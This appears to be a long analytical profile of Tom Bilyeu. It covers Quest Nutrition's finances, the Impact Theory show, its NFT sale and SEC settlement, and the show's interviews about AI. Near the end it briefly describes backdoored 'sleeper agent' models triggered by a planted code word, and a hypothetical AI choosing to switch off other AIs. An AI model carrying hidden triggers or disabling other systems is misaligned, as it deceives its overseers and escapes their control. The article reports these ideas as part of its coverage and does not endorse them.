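# Tom Bilyeu: from Quest Nutrition to Impact Theory and its interviews on AI

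## Building and leaving Quest Nutrition, 2010 to 2019

Tom Bilyeu is an American entrepreneur who made his money in protein bars and now hosts Impact Theory, an interview show on YouTube and podcast platforms. AI has been a recurring subject of the show since 2023, and Bilyeu also argues about it himself, both there and on other people's programmes. His business reputation rests mostly on one company, Quest Nutrition.

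Bilyeu went to film school, but his first business success came in software. With his partners Ron Penna and Mike Osborn, he ran Awareness Technologies, which sold data loss prevention software to detect and block confidential files leaving a company's computers. Fox News' *How Quest Won the Battle of the Protein Bars*, a reprint of a September 2016 profile in the food magazine Bon Appétit, gives Bilyeu's account of why they gave it up. He recalled standing in a conference room above the Pacific and telling his partners that he was "completely miserable". They sold the company in 2010. Bilyeu grew up in what the profile calls a morbidly obese family in Tacoma, Washington, and he wanted Quest to end metabolic disease, the group of illnesses linked to obesity that includes diabetes.

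Before the company existed, Penna's wife Shannan, a fitness trainer, was making the bars in her kitchen. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported in 2019 that she sent them to the software office, where even colleagues who never went to a gym liked them. The first product was based on her recipe, and the three men worked on it at night with rolling pins and knives while still running the software firm. Penna became chief executive, Bilyeu president and Osborn chief financial officer. Most accounts name only these three as founders, though Balf, in *Quest Nutrition Acquired By Simply Good Foods Co. for $1 Billion Dollars*, also includes Bilyeu's wife Lisa among the people who started Quest. Simply Good Foods, which later bought Quest, included Quest's audited accounts in its *Form 8-K* (2019), a filing with the US securities regulator. The accounts list three equal founding stakes, which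 matches the shorter list of founders.

### Growth from a very small base

In answers on Reddit collected by AllTopStartups, Bilyeu said the founders started with roughly $10,000 of their own money. That was enough while they made bars by hand, but machines cost far more. Sugar keeps a bar mix soft and easy to push through equipment, and Quest's bars had none added. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal (2014), the founders spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on machinery that could not handle the mix, until Osborn, who had grown up on a farm, used a saw and a welder to rearrange the line so that it cut the bars earlier in the process.

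Quest continued to make its own bars and modify its own machines. In a 2015 Food Business News interview, *How this protein bar brand grew 57,000% in three years*, Bilyeu said the company was proudest of this engineering work. He also said that more than 40 people worked full time on new products and that a new flavour took about a thousand trial versions.

Sales were slow at first. By 2011 Quest was getting one or two orders a day, and Bilyeu remembered people refusing even free bars because they assumed all protein bars were junk. He and Bon Appétit both credited Instagram with changing this. Quest looked for people who were already very fit and had a large following, and sent them free bars. "People with six packs are walking billboards," Bilyeu said. One of them, Ashley Hooman, had started posting pictures of Quest bars in 2013 after buying two in a shop. A Quest employee asked for her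 address in a comment on one of her photographs, and for about a year she received a box every few months, along with bars to give away to her followers and flavours that were not yet on sale. Another, Kim Capella, published close to 100 recipes that used Quest bars. The company flew her to a fitness trade show in Las Vegas and paid her to work on its stand.

Timing helped Quest grow. Women were taking up weightlifting in large numbers and talking about it on Instagram. Most rival products still used packaging aimed at male bodybuilders, while Quest's wrappers showed cinnamon buns and biscuits. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the free bars and how much from a low-sugar product arriving just as this market opened up, and nobody seems to have tried to separate the two.

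The growth itself is well documented, though the famous figure for it needs some unpacking. Inc., an American business magazine, ranks private companies each year by their revenue growth over three years, and in 2014 it placed Quest second in the country with 57,348%. Growth of 57,000% means that revenue ended at about 571 times its starting level: the original amount plus 570 times as much again. Inc.'s exact percentage gives a multiple of about 574. Quest's revenue in 2013 was $82.6 million, so the starting figure was

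$82.6 million ÷ 574 ≈ $144,000,

the takings of a business in its first year, when the founders were still cutting bars by hand.

The growth percentage depends heavily on that base. In a rival ranking, the Los Angeles Business Journal measured growth from 2011 instead of 2010, by which time Quest was already taking in $3.1 million a year. On that measure the company grew by 2,517% and ranked third in the county. Starting one year later cuts the percentage by a factor of more than twenty. Multiplying revenue by 26 in two years is still extraordinary, and I think the $82 million is a better measure of the achievement than either percentage.

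Quest's growth figure has also been misreported. Global Trade magazine reported that Quest grew from $123,000 to nearly $200 million, which would be growth of about 160,000%. Those two amounts match the figures for Fuhu, the children's tablet maker that came first on the same Inc. list.

### Outside money, a new recipe and the layoffs

Quest took its first known outside money in June 2012, when it signed a loan agreement with Montage Capital. The agreement entitled the lender to a percentage of what the owners received if they sold all or part of the company. Quest had other bank debt by early 2015. The usual statement that it had no outside money for five years is therefore true only if loans are excluded.

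In March 2015 the founders sold a minority stake to VMG Partners, a private equity firm, in a deal that valued Quest at $900 million. The audited accounts put VMG's stake at $150 million and describe an unusual condition. If VMG still held its units after five years, Quest had to pay it three times its investment, about $450 million, in April 2020. An investor would probably pay more for units with that promise than for ordinary shares, so the $900 million probably somewhat overstates what the whole company was worth. The valuation is also inexact, since dividing $150 million by VMG's share of the units gives about $800 million or $1.1 billion, depending on the class of unit. Much of the money seems to have gone to the owners. VMG bought units from the founders, and Quest took out a $120 million credit facility at the same time, partly to pay distributions to its members.

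In October 2014 a wellness blogger, Ksenia Avdulova, told readers to avoid Quest bars. Her complaints included the sweetener sucralose and a fibre called isomalto-oligosaccharides, which gives some people indigestion. Avdulova was not a nutritionist and was writing from her own experience, but her post spread within days. In 2016 Quest replaced the fibre with soluble corn fibre, which upset customers who had liked the old bars. Hooman, who had been eating two or three a day, noticed the change in taste, checked the label and stopped buying them. Sales fell sharply, and Quest changed the recipe again later that year.

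The accounts show some of the strain. In *Quest Nutrition president* (2015), Bilyeu had told FoodNavigator-USA that revenue was still growing at triple-digit rates and that products were on sale in almost 80 countries. Yet Quest began 2016 with $69,000 in cash, and in April the founders lent it $9.7 million at 10% interest. At year end it booked an $18.3 million loss on a contract for a bar ingredient because it had committed to buy more than it expected to use. Revenue for 2016 was $350.8 million. If sales really had doubled in both 2014 and 2015, they would have already reached about $330 million, which would mean growth nearly stopped in 2016.

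Bilyeu left Quest in October 2016 to start Impact Theory with Lisa Bilyeu. A year earlier he had told Food Business News that ending metabolic disease would take about 25 years. He appears to have kept his share of the company, since the three founding stakes were still the same size at the end of 2018.

Revenue fell by 22% in 2017. That August Quest gave notice that it would close its two Los Angeles County factories, with 402 layoffs in the City of Industry and 122 in Walnut. Narayan, in *Quest Nutrition to Close L.A. Manufacturing Sites, Lay Off 524 Workers*, quoted the new chief executive, Dave Ritterbush, who said that outside manufacturers would help Quest meet growing demand, a claim that is hard to reconcile with that year's accounts. The value of the company's property and equipment, including the machinery Bilyeu had been so proud of, fell from $44.5 million at the end of 2016 to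 $0.4 million a year later. Bilyeu had left by the time of the closures, but the factories dated from his presidency, and the accounts don't show how much of the responsibility belongs to the old management and how much to the new.

Two smaller problems also began while he was president. In June 2015, workers filed a class action over wages, meal breaks and rest periods, and Quest settled the case for $1.2 million. In July 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2017) accepts that Quest had dealt with the violations but does not list them.

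### The sale and the billion-dollar claim

Simply Good Foods, the owner of the Atkins diet brand, announced on August 21, 2019 that it would buy Quest for $1 billion in cash. After tax benefits, the net price was about $870 million, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Simply Good Foods Company to Acquire Quest Nutrition for $1 Billion* (2019). The deal closed in November.

Quest needed a deal of some kind. The $450 million for VMG and the last instalment of a bank loan were both due in spring 2020, and Quest had ended 2018 with $2.1 million in cash. Its auditors, Deloitte, therefore drew attention to substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. Quest had operating income of $9.8 million in 2018, but its growing debt to VMG turned this into a net loss of $61.3 million. The sale would pay off VMG and the lenders. Based on the balances at the end of 2018, that leaves very roughly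 $470 million, before the costs of the deal, for the three founders and the employees who held units.

| Year | Quest's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about $0.14 million | worked back from Inc.'s growth figure |
| 2011 | $3.1 million | Los Angeles Business Journal |
| 2012 | $21.0 million | Los Angeles Business Journal |
| 2013 | $82.1 million | Los Angeles Business Journal |
| 2016 | $350.8 million | audited accounts, Simply Good Foods |
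| 2017 | $274.1 million | audited accounts, Simply Good Foods |
| 2018 | $296.3 million | audited accounts, Simply Good Foods |

Bilyeu's promoters give a shorter account of Quest's growth. On its page *Tom Bilyeu*, the agency Executive Speakers lists his fee as $50,000 to $100,000 and says he built Quest into a billion-dollar business "in just 5 years, all without outside funding". His guest biography on The Peter Attia Drive, a health and longevity podcast, describes a startup "valued at over $1 billion". Journalists have repeated the claim, including at Bon Appétit, which wrote of a billion-dollar company in under five years.

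The "billion-dollar" claim is wrong if it refers to sales. Quest's audited revenue never came near $1 billion in the years before the sale, although Peckenpaugh (2018), in *Quest Nutrition*, put global sales above that figure in a year when the accounts show $296.3 million. If the claim refers to value, it rounds up the $900 million valuation reported five years after the founding. Quest's value reached $1 billion in 2019, nine years after the founding and nearly three years after Bilyeu left.

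The claim about funding on the agency's page is weaker. Quest had borrowed from Montage in 2012, and the $900 million valuation exists only because an outside investor bought in. The founders did reach $82 million in annual revenue without selling any shares to investors, which few food companies manage. The accounts would support that claim better than the agency's.

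## Impact Theory: the show, its audience and the token sale

Bilyeu already had a talk show when he left Quest in October 2016. Quest had built a studio to make its own videos, and while he was president he hosted a weekly interview series called Inside Quest. He told the nutrition company H.V.M.N. that he "just ended up spinning that out into a standalone company". According to an early blurb for the new show, Impact Theory, reproduced by Peliplat, viewers had watched Inside Quest over 100 million times.

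Bilyeu moved from Quest to Impact Theory because he had come to think better food was not enough. He had worked in inner cities since he was 18, and at Quest he had hired hundreds of people who grew up in them. Seeing how that upbringing affected the way they thought, he decided he also had to address what he called "the pandemic of the mind". He had tried to stretch Quest's brand to cover both food and mindset, but found it difficult and likely to be very expensive.

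Impact Theory was originally planned as more than a talk show. Inverse, an online magazine, quoted a 2017 post that gave the aim as building "the world's largest library of empowering Intellectual Property", partly by incubating businesses with a social mission. Bilyeu worked with companies including Modius Health, whose headset was meant to reduce body fat by stimulating a nerve behind the ear. He told H.V.M.N. that he had "no idea if it's gonna end up being real". By 2024, Impact Theory's description of itself mentioned only content.

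The show was running by August 2, 2017, when Bilyeu and his wife Lisa recorded an episode about living with a partner's serious illness.

### From mindset to geopolitics

The show's early blurb promised "the secrets to success". The interviews were long: one with investor Ray Dalio in November 2019 lasted more than an hour, and one with Harvard professor Arthur Brooks in May 2022 lasted an hour and 42 minutes. The company has released some interviews, including one with journalist Annie Jacobsen in 2024, as two separate audio episodes.

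Impact Theory replays old episodes for paying subscribers. The listing in Apple Podcasts' *Impact Theory with Tom Bilyeu Extra Impact* shows their original dates and gives a rough idea of how the subjects changed. In August 2018 Bilyeu answered listeners' questions about using their "dark side" as motivation. Dalio founded one of the world's largest hedge funds, but in 2019 he and Bilyeu talked mostly about ego, blind spots and meditation. In May 2022 Brooks discussed happiness, and Datis Kharrazian, a functional medicine practitioner, discussed brain inflammation. Two years later Jacobsen explained how a nuclear war might start. By then Bilyeu had also been interviewing guests about AI for about a year.

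The company chose these replays, so they may make the early years look more uniform than they were. The show's descriptions are better evidence of a deliberate change. In May 2024 the subscriber feed still offered help to "achieve unprecedented goals". A year later, the main feed, listed on Apple Podcasts as *Tom Bilyeu's Impact Theory*, offered "the truth behind the headlines" on subjects including geopolitics, economics and AI. One episode that spring covered the US-China tariff war, currency manipulation, chip manufacturing and the price of gold. The company had moved much of the older self-improvement material to a spin-off podcast, *Tom Bilyeu's Mindset Playbook*.

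Bilyeu also began to talk more himself. In spring 2025 the feed advertised one guest interview and three episodes of The Tom Bilyeu Show each week. On that show, he and a co-host, Drew, discuss the news. By mid-2026, according to a promotional profile on Yespress, the company was publishing five episodes a week, including two deep dives.

A deep dive is a scripted video of 30 to 50 minutes in which Bilyeu speaks to the camera about a single idea, with other footage cut in. He described the format in a June 2025 interview with the Next Wave podcast, published as *In conversation with Tom Bilyeu, Impact Theory* (Wolfe, 2025). Before he started drafting with AI tools, each script took him about a month. His most popular deep dive at the time of the interview was about *The Creature from Jekyll Island*, a book that attacks the US Federal Reserve. Deep dives "present things as facts", he said,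 so he looks up the claims before using them. Unlike an interview, a deep dive has no guest who can object if he gets something wrong.

The show earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and it promotes Bilyeu's business courses. Sponsors in 2024 included Range Rover and the online therapy firm BetterHelp. Many offers come with a discount code such as IMPACT or THEORY, which is typical of host-read adverts. The 2025 episode that discussed record gold prices also carried an advert for a gold dealer, with a web address that included Bilyeu's first name.

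### Counting the audience

The show clearly has a large audience, but the figures for it come from different places and measure different things.

| Date | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | over 618,000 YouTube subscribers | channel count reported by Inverse |
| May 2024 | over half a billion "organic views" | Impact Theory's own claim |
| August 2024 | over a billion views | Impact Theory's own claim |
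| Spring 2025 | 4.8 out of 5, from 145 ratings | one national Apple Podcasts page |
| May 2026 | about 4.6 million YouTube subscribers | channel count given by a speakers' agency |

The subscriber counts are the most useful because anyone can check them on YouTube. They grew more than sevenfold in under eight years.

The view totals are harder to interpret. The company's claim rose from half a billion to a billion between May and August 2024. The show can hardly have gained that many views in three months, so either the earlier text was out of date or the two claims cover different things. The first was about Bilyeu's content, and the second, in Impact Theory's *Billion-Dollar Entrepreneur Faces His Biggest Challenge Yet*, was about the whole media company. Big Idea Speakers, the agency that gave the 2026 subscriber count, credits the YouTube channel with "hundreds of millions of views" and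 calls Impact Theory a "billion-view" company on the same page. Both can be true if much of the billion came from other channels and platforms. The agency also says the podcast is in the top 0.01% worldwide, but doesn't name a chart or a date.

Even an exact total would be weak evidence of influence. Each play counts as a view, so one regular viewer can account for hundreds of views. A billion views would average about 217 per current subscriber, although many people watch without subscribing. The totals also don't show how much of a video people watched or whether they believed it. In 2024 the company claimed that its online school had "quantifiably" improved the lives of more than 10,000 people, but it did not say how it measured the improvement.

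### Comics and a video game

Bilyeu has often described the interviews as part of a larger plan to make entertainment. The Good Life Project podcast introduced him as trying to build "the next Disney", with a focus on impact as well as entertainment. At New York Comic Con, Sean Joseph, a member of his staff, told the trade site ICv2 that Bilyeu saw fiction as the key to changing people's lives, and that the company would publish "only" empowering content.

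Its first comic was Neon Future, which Bilyeu created with the DJ Steve Aoki and the comics writer Jim Krueger. The Pullbox's *Pullbox Previews* lists March 27, 2019 as the first issue's release date. The story is set about 30 years from now, in an America that has outlawed advanced technology and is close to civil war over the Augmented, people with technological implants. Krueger told CBR, a comics news site, that the first four issues had sold twice as many copies as the highest early estimates, though that may still be a small number if the estimates were cautious. According to Avila, in *Steve Aoki takes his Neon Future comic digital*, Bilyeu was already planning to leave monthly print when the pandemic disrupted that market, and he moved the series to digital release in July 2020.

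The video game, Project Kyzen, has been a much bigger commitment. GamesBeat's *Project Kyzen launches on August 22 with custom Bruce Lee avatar* dates the game's announcement to 2022, after the token sale. A promotional article from mid-2023, LA Weekly's *Tom Bilyeu and Impact Theory’s Quest to Revolutionize the Entertainment Industry*, described the game as an online world with characters and items stored on a blockchain, and gave the studio's main audience as children aged 11 to 15. Players could already make avatars, and the company planned to open the game world that August and add competitive play by the holidays.

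Project Kyzen took a year longer than that. An early test version came out on August 22, 2024, with five small battle arenas and a playable Bruce Lee. Impact Theory said it had by then spent "millions of dollars and tens of thousands of man-hours". In June 2025 Bilyeu told the Next Wave hosts that the game was still in development after three and a half years. He said he had begun to despair over the "cash burn" until AI tools cut the cost of making characters. He joked that everything else he does is "just a ruse" to afford making games. Big Idea Speakers still listed the game among his work in May 2026, but a finished version does not seem to have come out.

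### The Founder's Key sale

Impact Theory held the sale that caused its legal trouble from October 13 to December 6, 2021, about three and a half years before that interview. It sold NFTs called Founder's Keys in three price tiers, Legendary, Heroic and Relentless. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique digital identifier on a blockchain that certifies who owns an associated item or right. Buyers paid in ether, a cryptocurrency. The company sold 13,921 keys for $29,896,237, or about $2,150 each on average. *Company charged with unregistered NFT offering in first-of-its-kind action* (Tonkovic, 2023) takes these totals from the order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, later issued.

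Impact Theory promoted the keys at live events and in interviews. It told people who were considering paying 1.5 ether for a key that they would get "some massive amount more than that". It asked them to imagine having "gotten in on Disney when they were doing Steamboat Willie", the 1928 cartoon that made Mickey Mouse famous. It said this was how it thought of the Legendary tier. It also said the proceeds would go towards development, more staff and more projects.

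The keys began trading on other platforms immediately, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Impact Theory had programmed the keys to pay it 10% of every resale. It collected about $978,000 this way, which implies that holders resold keys for nearly $10 million in total.

The company offered to buy back keys in December 2021, the month the sale ended, and again in August 2022. Holders returned 2,936 keys, about a fifth of the total, for roughly $7.7 million in ether, or about $2,600 a key. This was more than the average sale price, perhaps because holders returned more of the expensive keys or because the price of ether had changed.

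### Were the keys securities?

A company that offers securities to the US public must register the offering with the SEC and disclose detailed information about its business, unless an exemption applies. Impact Theory had not registered, and the SEC found no exemption, so the case depended on whether the keys were securities. US law counts investment contracts as securities, so the keys could qualify even though they were not shares and paid no dividend. The Supreme Court set the test for an investment contract in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co. in 1946. As the law firm O'Melveny explains, buyers must put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

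Buyers put in money, since they paid in ether. There is also good evidence of a common enterprise. According to the SEC's *Order Appointing Fund Administrator, Setting Administrator’s Bond Amount* (2024), Impact Theory collected the proceeds in a single crypto wallet and paid some of its suppliers from it. Mayer Brown's *For the First Time, the US SEC Sanctions an NFT Issuer* (2023) quotes the company's stated goal that buyers should be "enriched" along with its founders and staff. As for the efforts of others, the company would make the comics and games, but the 2021 craze for NFTs could also have pushed up prices without any work by Impact Theory.

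Whether buyers expected a profit is more debatable. The company mostly promised "value", which a fan might reasonably take to mean access and perks. But the Disney comparison makes little sense except as a promise of financial gain. Some buyers clearly understood it that way, including one who wrote that buying a key was like "investing in Disney, Call of Duty, and YouTube all at once".

In a dissent published by the SEC, commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda said the statements were "not the kinds of promises that form an investment contract". They argued that the agency does not routinely pursue people who sell watches or paintings with vague talk of building up the brand, even if a stronger brand would raise the resale value. The comparison has some force, but a watchmaker does not usually tell customers that their money will fund products meant to make the watch more valuable. The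 SEC's position seems stronger, although no court ruled on the question because Impact Theory settled.

Peirce and Uyeda also doubted that the case was worth bringing even if the keys were securities. The usual remedy for a failure to register is to offer buyers their money back, and the two commissioners thought the buybacks had already done that. They agreed that people had reason to worry about hype that led buyers to spend almost $30 million on tokens with little idea of how they would use or profit from them. But they complained that the SEC should have issued guidance on NFTs before it started punishing people who sold them, and they ended with nine questions they wanted it to answer.

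### The settlement and the wait for repayment

In an order issued on August 28, 2023 (Release 33-11226), the SEC found that Impact Theory had sold securities without registering them. It was the agency's first enforcement action over NFTs. Impact Theory settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2023). The order did not include a fraud charge, and the company was the only respondent, so there was no finding against Bilyeu personally.

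Impact Theory paid $6,103,914, made up of $5.12 million in disgorgement (the return of money from the sale), $483,196 in interest and a $500,000 civil penalty. GamesBeat described the whole sum as fines, though only the civil penalty was a fine. The company also agreed to destroy the keys it still held, publish notice of the order on its websites and social media, and give up its resale royalty.

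The settlement left the company with much of what it had raised, about $17 million before costs and taxes. That is the sale proceeds plus royalties, minus the buybacks and the settlement. The figure is rough because ether lost most of its dollar value in 2022, and the amount Impact Theory kept depends on when it sold or spent its holdings. How much went into Project Kyzen is not public, though the timing and the promises to buyers suggest that some of it did.

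The SEC put the $6.1 million into a Fair Fund, a pool of money for investors who lost money. If every key that the company did not buy back had become worthless, the fund would cover a little over a quarter of what the original buyers paid for those keys, before the administrator's fees are deducted. The SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2024), dated December 18, made the plan final after nobody commented on the draft. The plan covers people who acquired keys between October 13, 2021 and August 27, 2023 and lost money under its formula.

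Simpluris, the fund's administrator, gave a narrower rule in its public notice, *All Individuals Who Purchased or Acquired Impact Theory Founder's Keys* (2025), which said that claimants must have acquired their keys by December 6, 2021, the last day of the original sale. Someone who bought a key from another holder in 2022 could have read the notice and wrongly concluded that they had no claim. The deadline for claims was August 15, 2025.

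Buyers had apparently received nothing from the fund by February 2026. The SEC normally issues a separate order before paying out such a fund, and its running list, *Distributions in Commission Administrative Proceedings* (2021), showed no such order for Impact Theory at that time. The wait was not unusual. Investors in BitClave, which had also sold unregistered crypto tokens, waited 21 months between the approval of their plan and the first payment order.

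## AI guests on the show since 2023

Bilyeu did his first long interviews about AI in the summer of 2023. In June he spoke to Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects. In July he spoke to Emad Mostaque, who was then running Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both men have since returned to the show.

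Bilyeu had already covered the subject on his own. Huberman Lab's listing dates his episode *Use AI to get ahead while others panic (PREPARE NOW)* to January 30, 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He advised mastering the new tools before other people did. AI is hard to find on the show before 2023. The older interviews that the company has replayed for subscribers were about other subjects, though he may well have discussed AI in passing.

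Mostaque returned in October 2024 for a two-part interview, "AI: Savior or Destroyer?", and again in September 2025. Gawdat also returned for a two-part interview, "AI Is Creating a New God". In November 2025 Bilyeu released a two-part interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task.

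Guests in 2026 have included two investors. Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark discussed whether AI is a bubble in the episode *Bill Gurley*, released on May 31. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE technology competitions, appeared in the episode *AGI Is Here*, which was out by June. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

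AI is now a regular subject of the show, but far from the only one. TuneIn, a radio and podcast app, lists a February 20, 2026 episode on New York's budget, housing costs and conspiracy theories. On May 28 a Bitcoin investor discussed "who really runs the world", and the June 2 episode was about free will. A news episode from about the same time ran for more than two hours and included a segment of just under 12 minutes on AI's role in society.

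### Greed, economics or the machines themselves

Gawdat, Mostaque and Yampolskiy all expect serious trouble from AI, but they disagree about the cause, and so about what to do.

Gawdat blames people for the danger of AI. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy with its own interview series, he treated intelligence as neutral and the arms race to build it as the danger. The title of his 2025 interview on *The Diary of a CEO* gives his timetable: *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* He discussed similar themes on Bilyeu's show, according to the episode descriptions. The first part of the "New God" interview was about a short-term dystopia caused by human greed, and the second was about rivalry between superpowers and the need for cooperation.

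This is the logic of an arms race. A company or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each keeps going even if they would all prefer a slower pace. This logic explains well why careful people might build something dangerous, but it is less help in getting out of the danger, because the rivalry makes the cooperation Gawdat wants difficult. Each side would also need a way to check that the others were keeping their word.

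Mostaque made an economic argument at length in Impact Theory's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025). He argued that the people and companies that do best are those that predict the world most accurately. Human brains limit how accurate those predictions can get, while AI can add more computing power and more copies of itself. He said that, even without AGI, companies will therefore stop hiring people for any job done at a screen and will spend whatever they earn on more computing power to stay ahead. He expected this to leave little profit to tax and no obvious way to support everyone who has lost a job.

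Mostaque said that the value of human mental work will become negative, because a person on a team of AIs would be its weakest member. That seems too strong, since an employer can leave the person off the team, so the value can't fall below zero. Even a worker who is worse than AI at everything can be worth hiring while computing power is scarce, because the AI can be used for more valuable work. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, doesn't guarantee a decent wage, though, and most of what Mostaque fears would follow if wages were too low to live on.

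His remedy is to give everyone their own AI, built on open-source models, and to create new money by issuing it to people for being human. He distrusts the big laboratories because, he said, an assistant run for profit "will never be on your side". He sees three possible futures. A few companies could control everything, countries could fight each other with rival AGIs, or many people could build a decentralised system together, which he prefers.

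Yampolskiy thinks it hardly matters who owns the technology. "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it," he told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast about energy, technology and the economy. He compared controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine", which would have to work without a single mistake however advanced AI became, even if someone hacked it or malicious people got hold of it. Complex software is not that reliable, and he sees no reason why something smarter than all of humanity would be. He therefore wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and considers a pause too weak.

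The word "perpetual" is important here. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year of a slip that ended humanity. The chance of getting through a century would be

0.99^100 ≈ 37%,

and it would keep falling towards zero after that. But this only follows if the yearly risk stays about the same. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%, however long people waited. So a lot depends on whether safety work can bring the risk down faster than growing capability pushes it up. The argument also needs the slip to be fatal. Ordinary software fails all the time, and people usually fix it and carry on.

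A permanent ban could fail at any time if one government or company secretly broke it. Yampolskiy is not hopeful about a ban either. In a separate interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he saw only a "tiny chance" that people would be sensible enough to settle for advanced AI tools. He added that he could be wrong and that someone might still find a mistake in his arguments.

His position is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's. Putting very capable open models in everyone's hands gives more people the chance to build a superintelligence that perhaps nobody can control, but if control is possible, a ban could deprive people of tools that would have helped them. The two men argued about this face to face in *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, an episode of Into the Impossible, which Bilyeu did not host.

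### How Bilyeu questioned Mostaque

The September 2025 interview with Mostaque shows both Bilyeu's strengths and his weaknesses as an interviewer. He had clearly read The Last Economy, the book Mostaque was promoting. He restated difficult ideas in simpler words, asked whether he had understood them, and said so when he didn't follow something.

Bilyeu challenged Mostaque most strongly on public spending. Mostaque had suggested that countries with large public sectors might suffer less disruption than the United States. Bilyeu replied that he was "not tracking how that statement makes any sense", because governments pay their workers out of taxes on private business. Mostaque conceded that a large public sector did not make a country more stable, since someone still has to pay for it.

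Bilyeu also doubted that people would behave as the plan required. He said an AI can tell someone not to smoke, but that person will smoke anyway and leave others with the bill. Later he asked why anyone who didn't have cancer would give cancer research computing power they could use themselves. Mostaque answered that nobody would have to, and that many people would buy into his scheme simply because they expected the price to rise. Bilyeu was also gloomier about unrest, calling Mostaque's prediction of "low level violence" very optimistic.

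Bilyeu was much less demanding about evidence. He introduced Mostaque as someone with "the credibility to back up the claim" and told listeners that, if Mostaque was right, they now had the mathematics to understand the future. Mostaque's framework multiplies four kinds of capital (material goods, intelligence, networks and diversity), so a society with none of one kind fails however much it has of the others. When Bilyeu asked what the mathematics predicted for the next few years, Mostaque compared the economy to a collapsing pile of sand and talked about teachers who could no longer set essays for homework. He gave no numbers from the model, and Bilyeu did not ask for any.

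The figures Mostaque did give were about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. He said that paying every American $16,000 a year would cost about $5 trillion, while the government collects about $4.9 trillion in tax. Bilyeu accepted this and later said that UBI was "not really possible". Such a payment would use up all of today's tax revenue, but the calculation leaves out what a government could collect from an economy in which, by Mostaque's own account, companies' revenue goes up. A tax on sales or computing power would still bring in money if profits disappeared. Mostaque's example of a company that never makes a profit was Amazon, though he immediately added that it makes some now.

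Bilyeu missed a bigger chance to question Mostaque about inflation. Early in the interview, Bilyeu argued that government deficits cause inflation, which has hollowed out the American middle class by punishing anyone who doesn't own property or shares. Mostaque mostly agreed but said they might discuss inflation later, which they never did. About half an hour after that exchange, Mostaque proposed creating new money and giving it to everyone, which Bilyeu summed up as money "created out of thin air". Bilyeu said he liked the idea but worried that people would waste the money. He did not ask whether it would push up prices, as his own theory suggests it would. Cheaper goods made by AI might offset the effect, but neither of them made that argument.

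The most serious lapse came when Bilyeu asked how his audience could "win in this moment". Mostaque recommended digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies. He said he had gone "all in" on his own new projects, chiefly Foundation Coin, a version of Bitcoin whose sales would pay for computers working on problems such as cancer. He expected it to be near the top of a coming boom. Bilyeu asked how buyers would choose which cause to support. Shortly afterwards, Bilyeu said, "Obviously you're not backing anything", and asked how to pick a good digital asset.

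Mostaque had just disclosed his interest in a coin he was selling, but Bilyeu never pointed out that this meant he might not be the best person to ask about buying coins. Bilyeu had more reason than most hosts to notice, because two years earlier his own company had paid $6.1 million over the way it sold its Founder's Keys. He did not mention that payment, even when the conversation turned to NFTs and he said that they "haven't gone anywhere".

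Bilyeu and Mostaque spent very little time on catastrophic risk. Mostaque described an AI that might logically choose to switch off every other AI, and said that some governments believe they are in a race to build one. He then moved on to trade and computer chips. Bilyeu did ask about hacking, and got a useful answer about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a code word planted in their training data. He did not return to the AI that switches off the others. The interview took place two months before Yampolskiy's episodes, and Bilyeu may have pressed other guests harder.

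### Titles and choice of guests

Bilyeu opened the Mostaque interview by saying that within 1,000 days, AI would make "the entire structure of our economy obsolete". Mostaque explained in the interview that he asked what the next thousand days would bring because about a thousand had passed since the launch of ChatGPT. (They recorded the interview on September 11, 2025, the 1,016th day.) He was also much less certain about the timing than the introduction suggested. "It could be three years, it could be 10 years," he said of the breakdown. The episode's title, however, fairly describes his argument.

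Some of the other titles are more alarming than the episodes seem to be. "AI: Savior or Destroyer?" suggests equal attention to benefits and harms, but the topics listed for the second part in the show notes on Metacast, a podcast app, are mostly benefits, including less bureaucracy, easier game-making, care for the elderly and household robots. "AI Is Creating a New God" sounds like a warning about machines, but the description blames human greed. The full titles of the Gawdat and Diamandis episodes end with "We're Not Ready" and "Society Isn't Ready". "Use AI to get ahead while others panic" offers calm, practical advice but was promoted with "PREPARE NOW" in capitals.

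The guests' views vary more than the episode titles do. Yampolskiy wants to stop work on superintelligence, Gawdat expects a terrible period followed by a very good one, and Diamandis has spent years promoting technology as a route to abundance. They all believe AI will transform society soon. None of them came on to argue that the technology is overrated or that fears about it are exaggerated, although the show has published so many episodes that it may have had such a guest.

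Gurley comes closest to being an AI skeptic, but the description of the interview suggests that his doubts were about investment. It cites the economist Carlota Perez, who found that real technological revolutions tend to bring financial bubbles. On that view, AI could still bring sweeping change even if many investors lost their money, as happened with the railways.

In a 2026 episode listed on the podcast site Plink, Bilyeu discussed why economists could not find AI's effect on jobs in the data if everyone was being laid off. He spoke with his co-host Drew and another member of his staff, but not with an economist.

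## Bilyeu's own arguments about AI

Bilyeu explained his view of AI at length in June 2025, as a guest on the Next Wave podcast. He thinks nobody can stop AI, so people should learn to use it as quickly as they can, even though he expects it to bring inequality, political violence and a loss of purpose. He has repeated parts of this argument elsewhere, often with a deadline.

### Why he thinks nobody can stop AI

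Bilyeu calls AI a weapons technology. In the interview with Wolfe, he put the chance of stopping it at 0%, "even if you riot in the streets". He argued that if the United States stopped, China would continue, and that if both countries agreed to stop, the only sensible move for each would be to lie and continue in secret.

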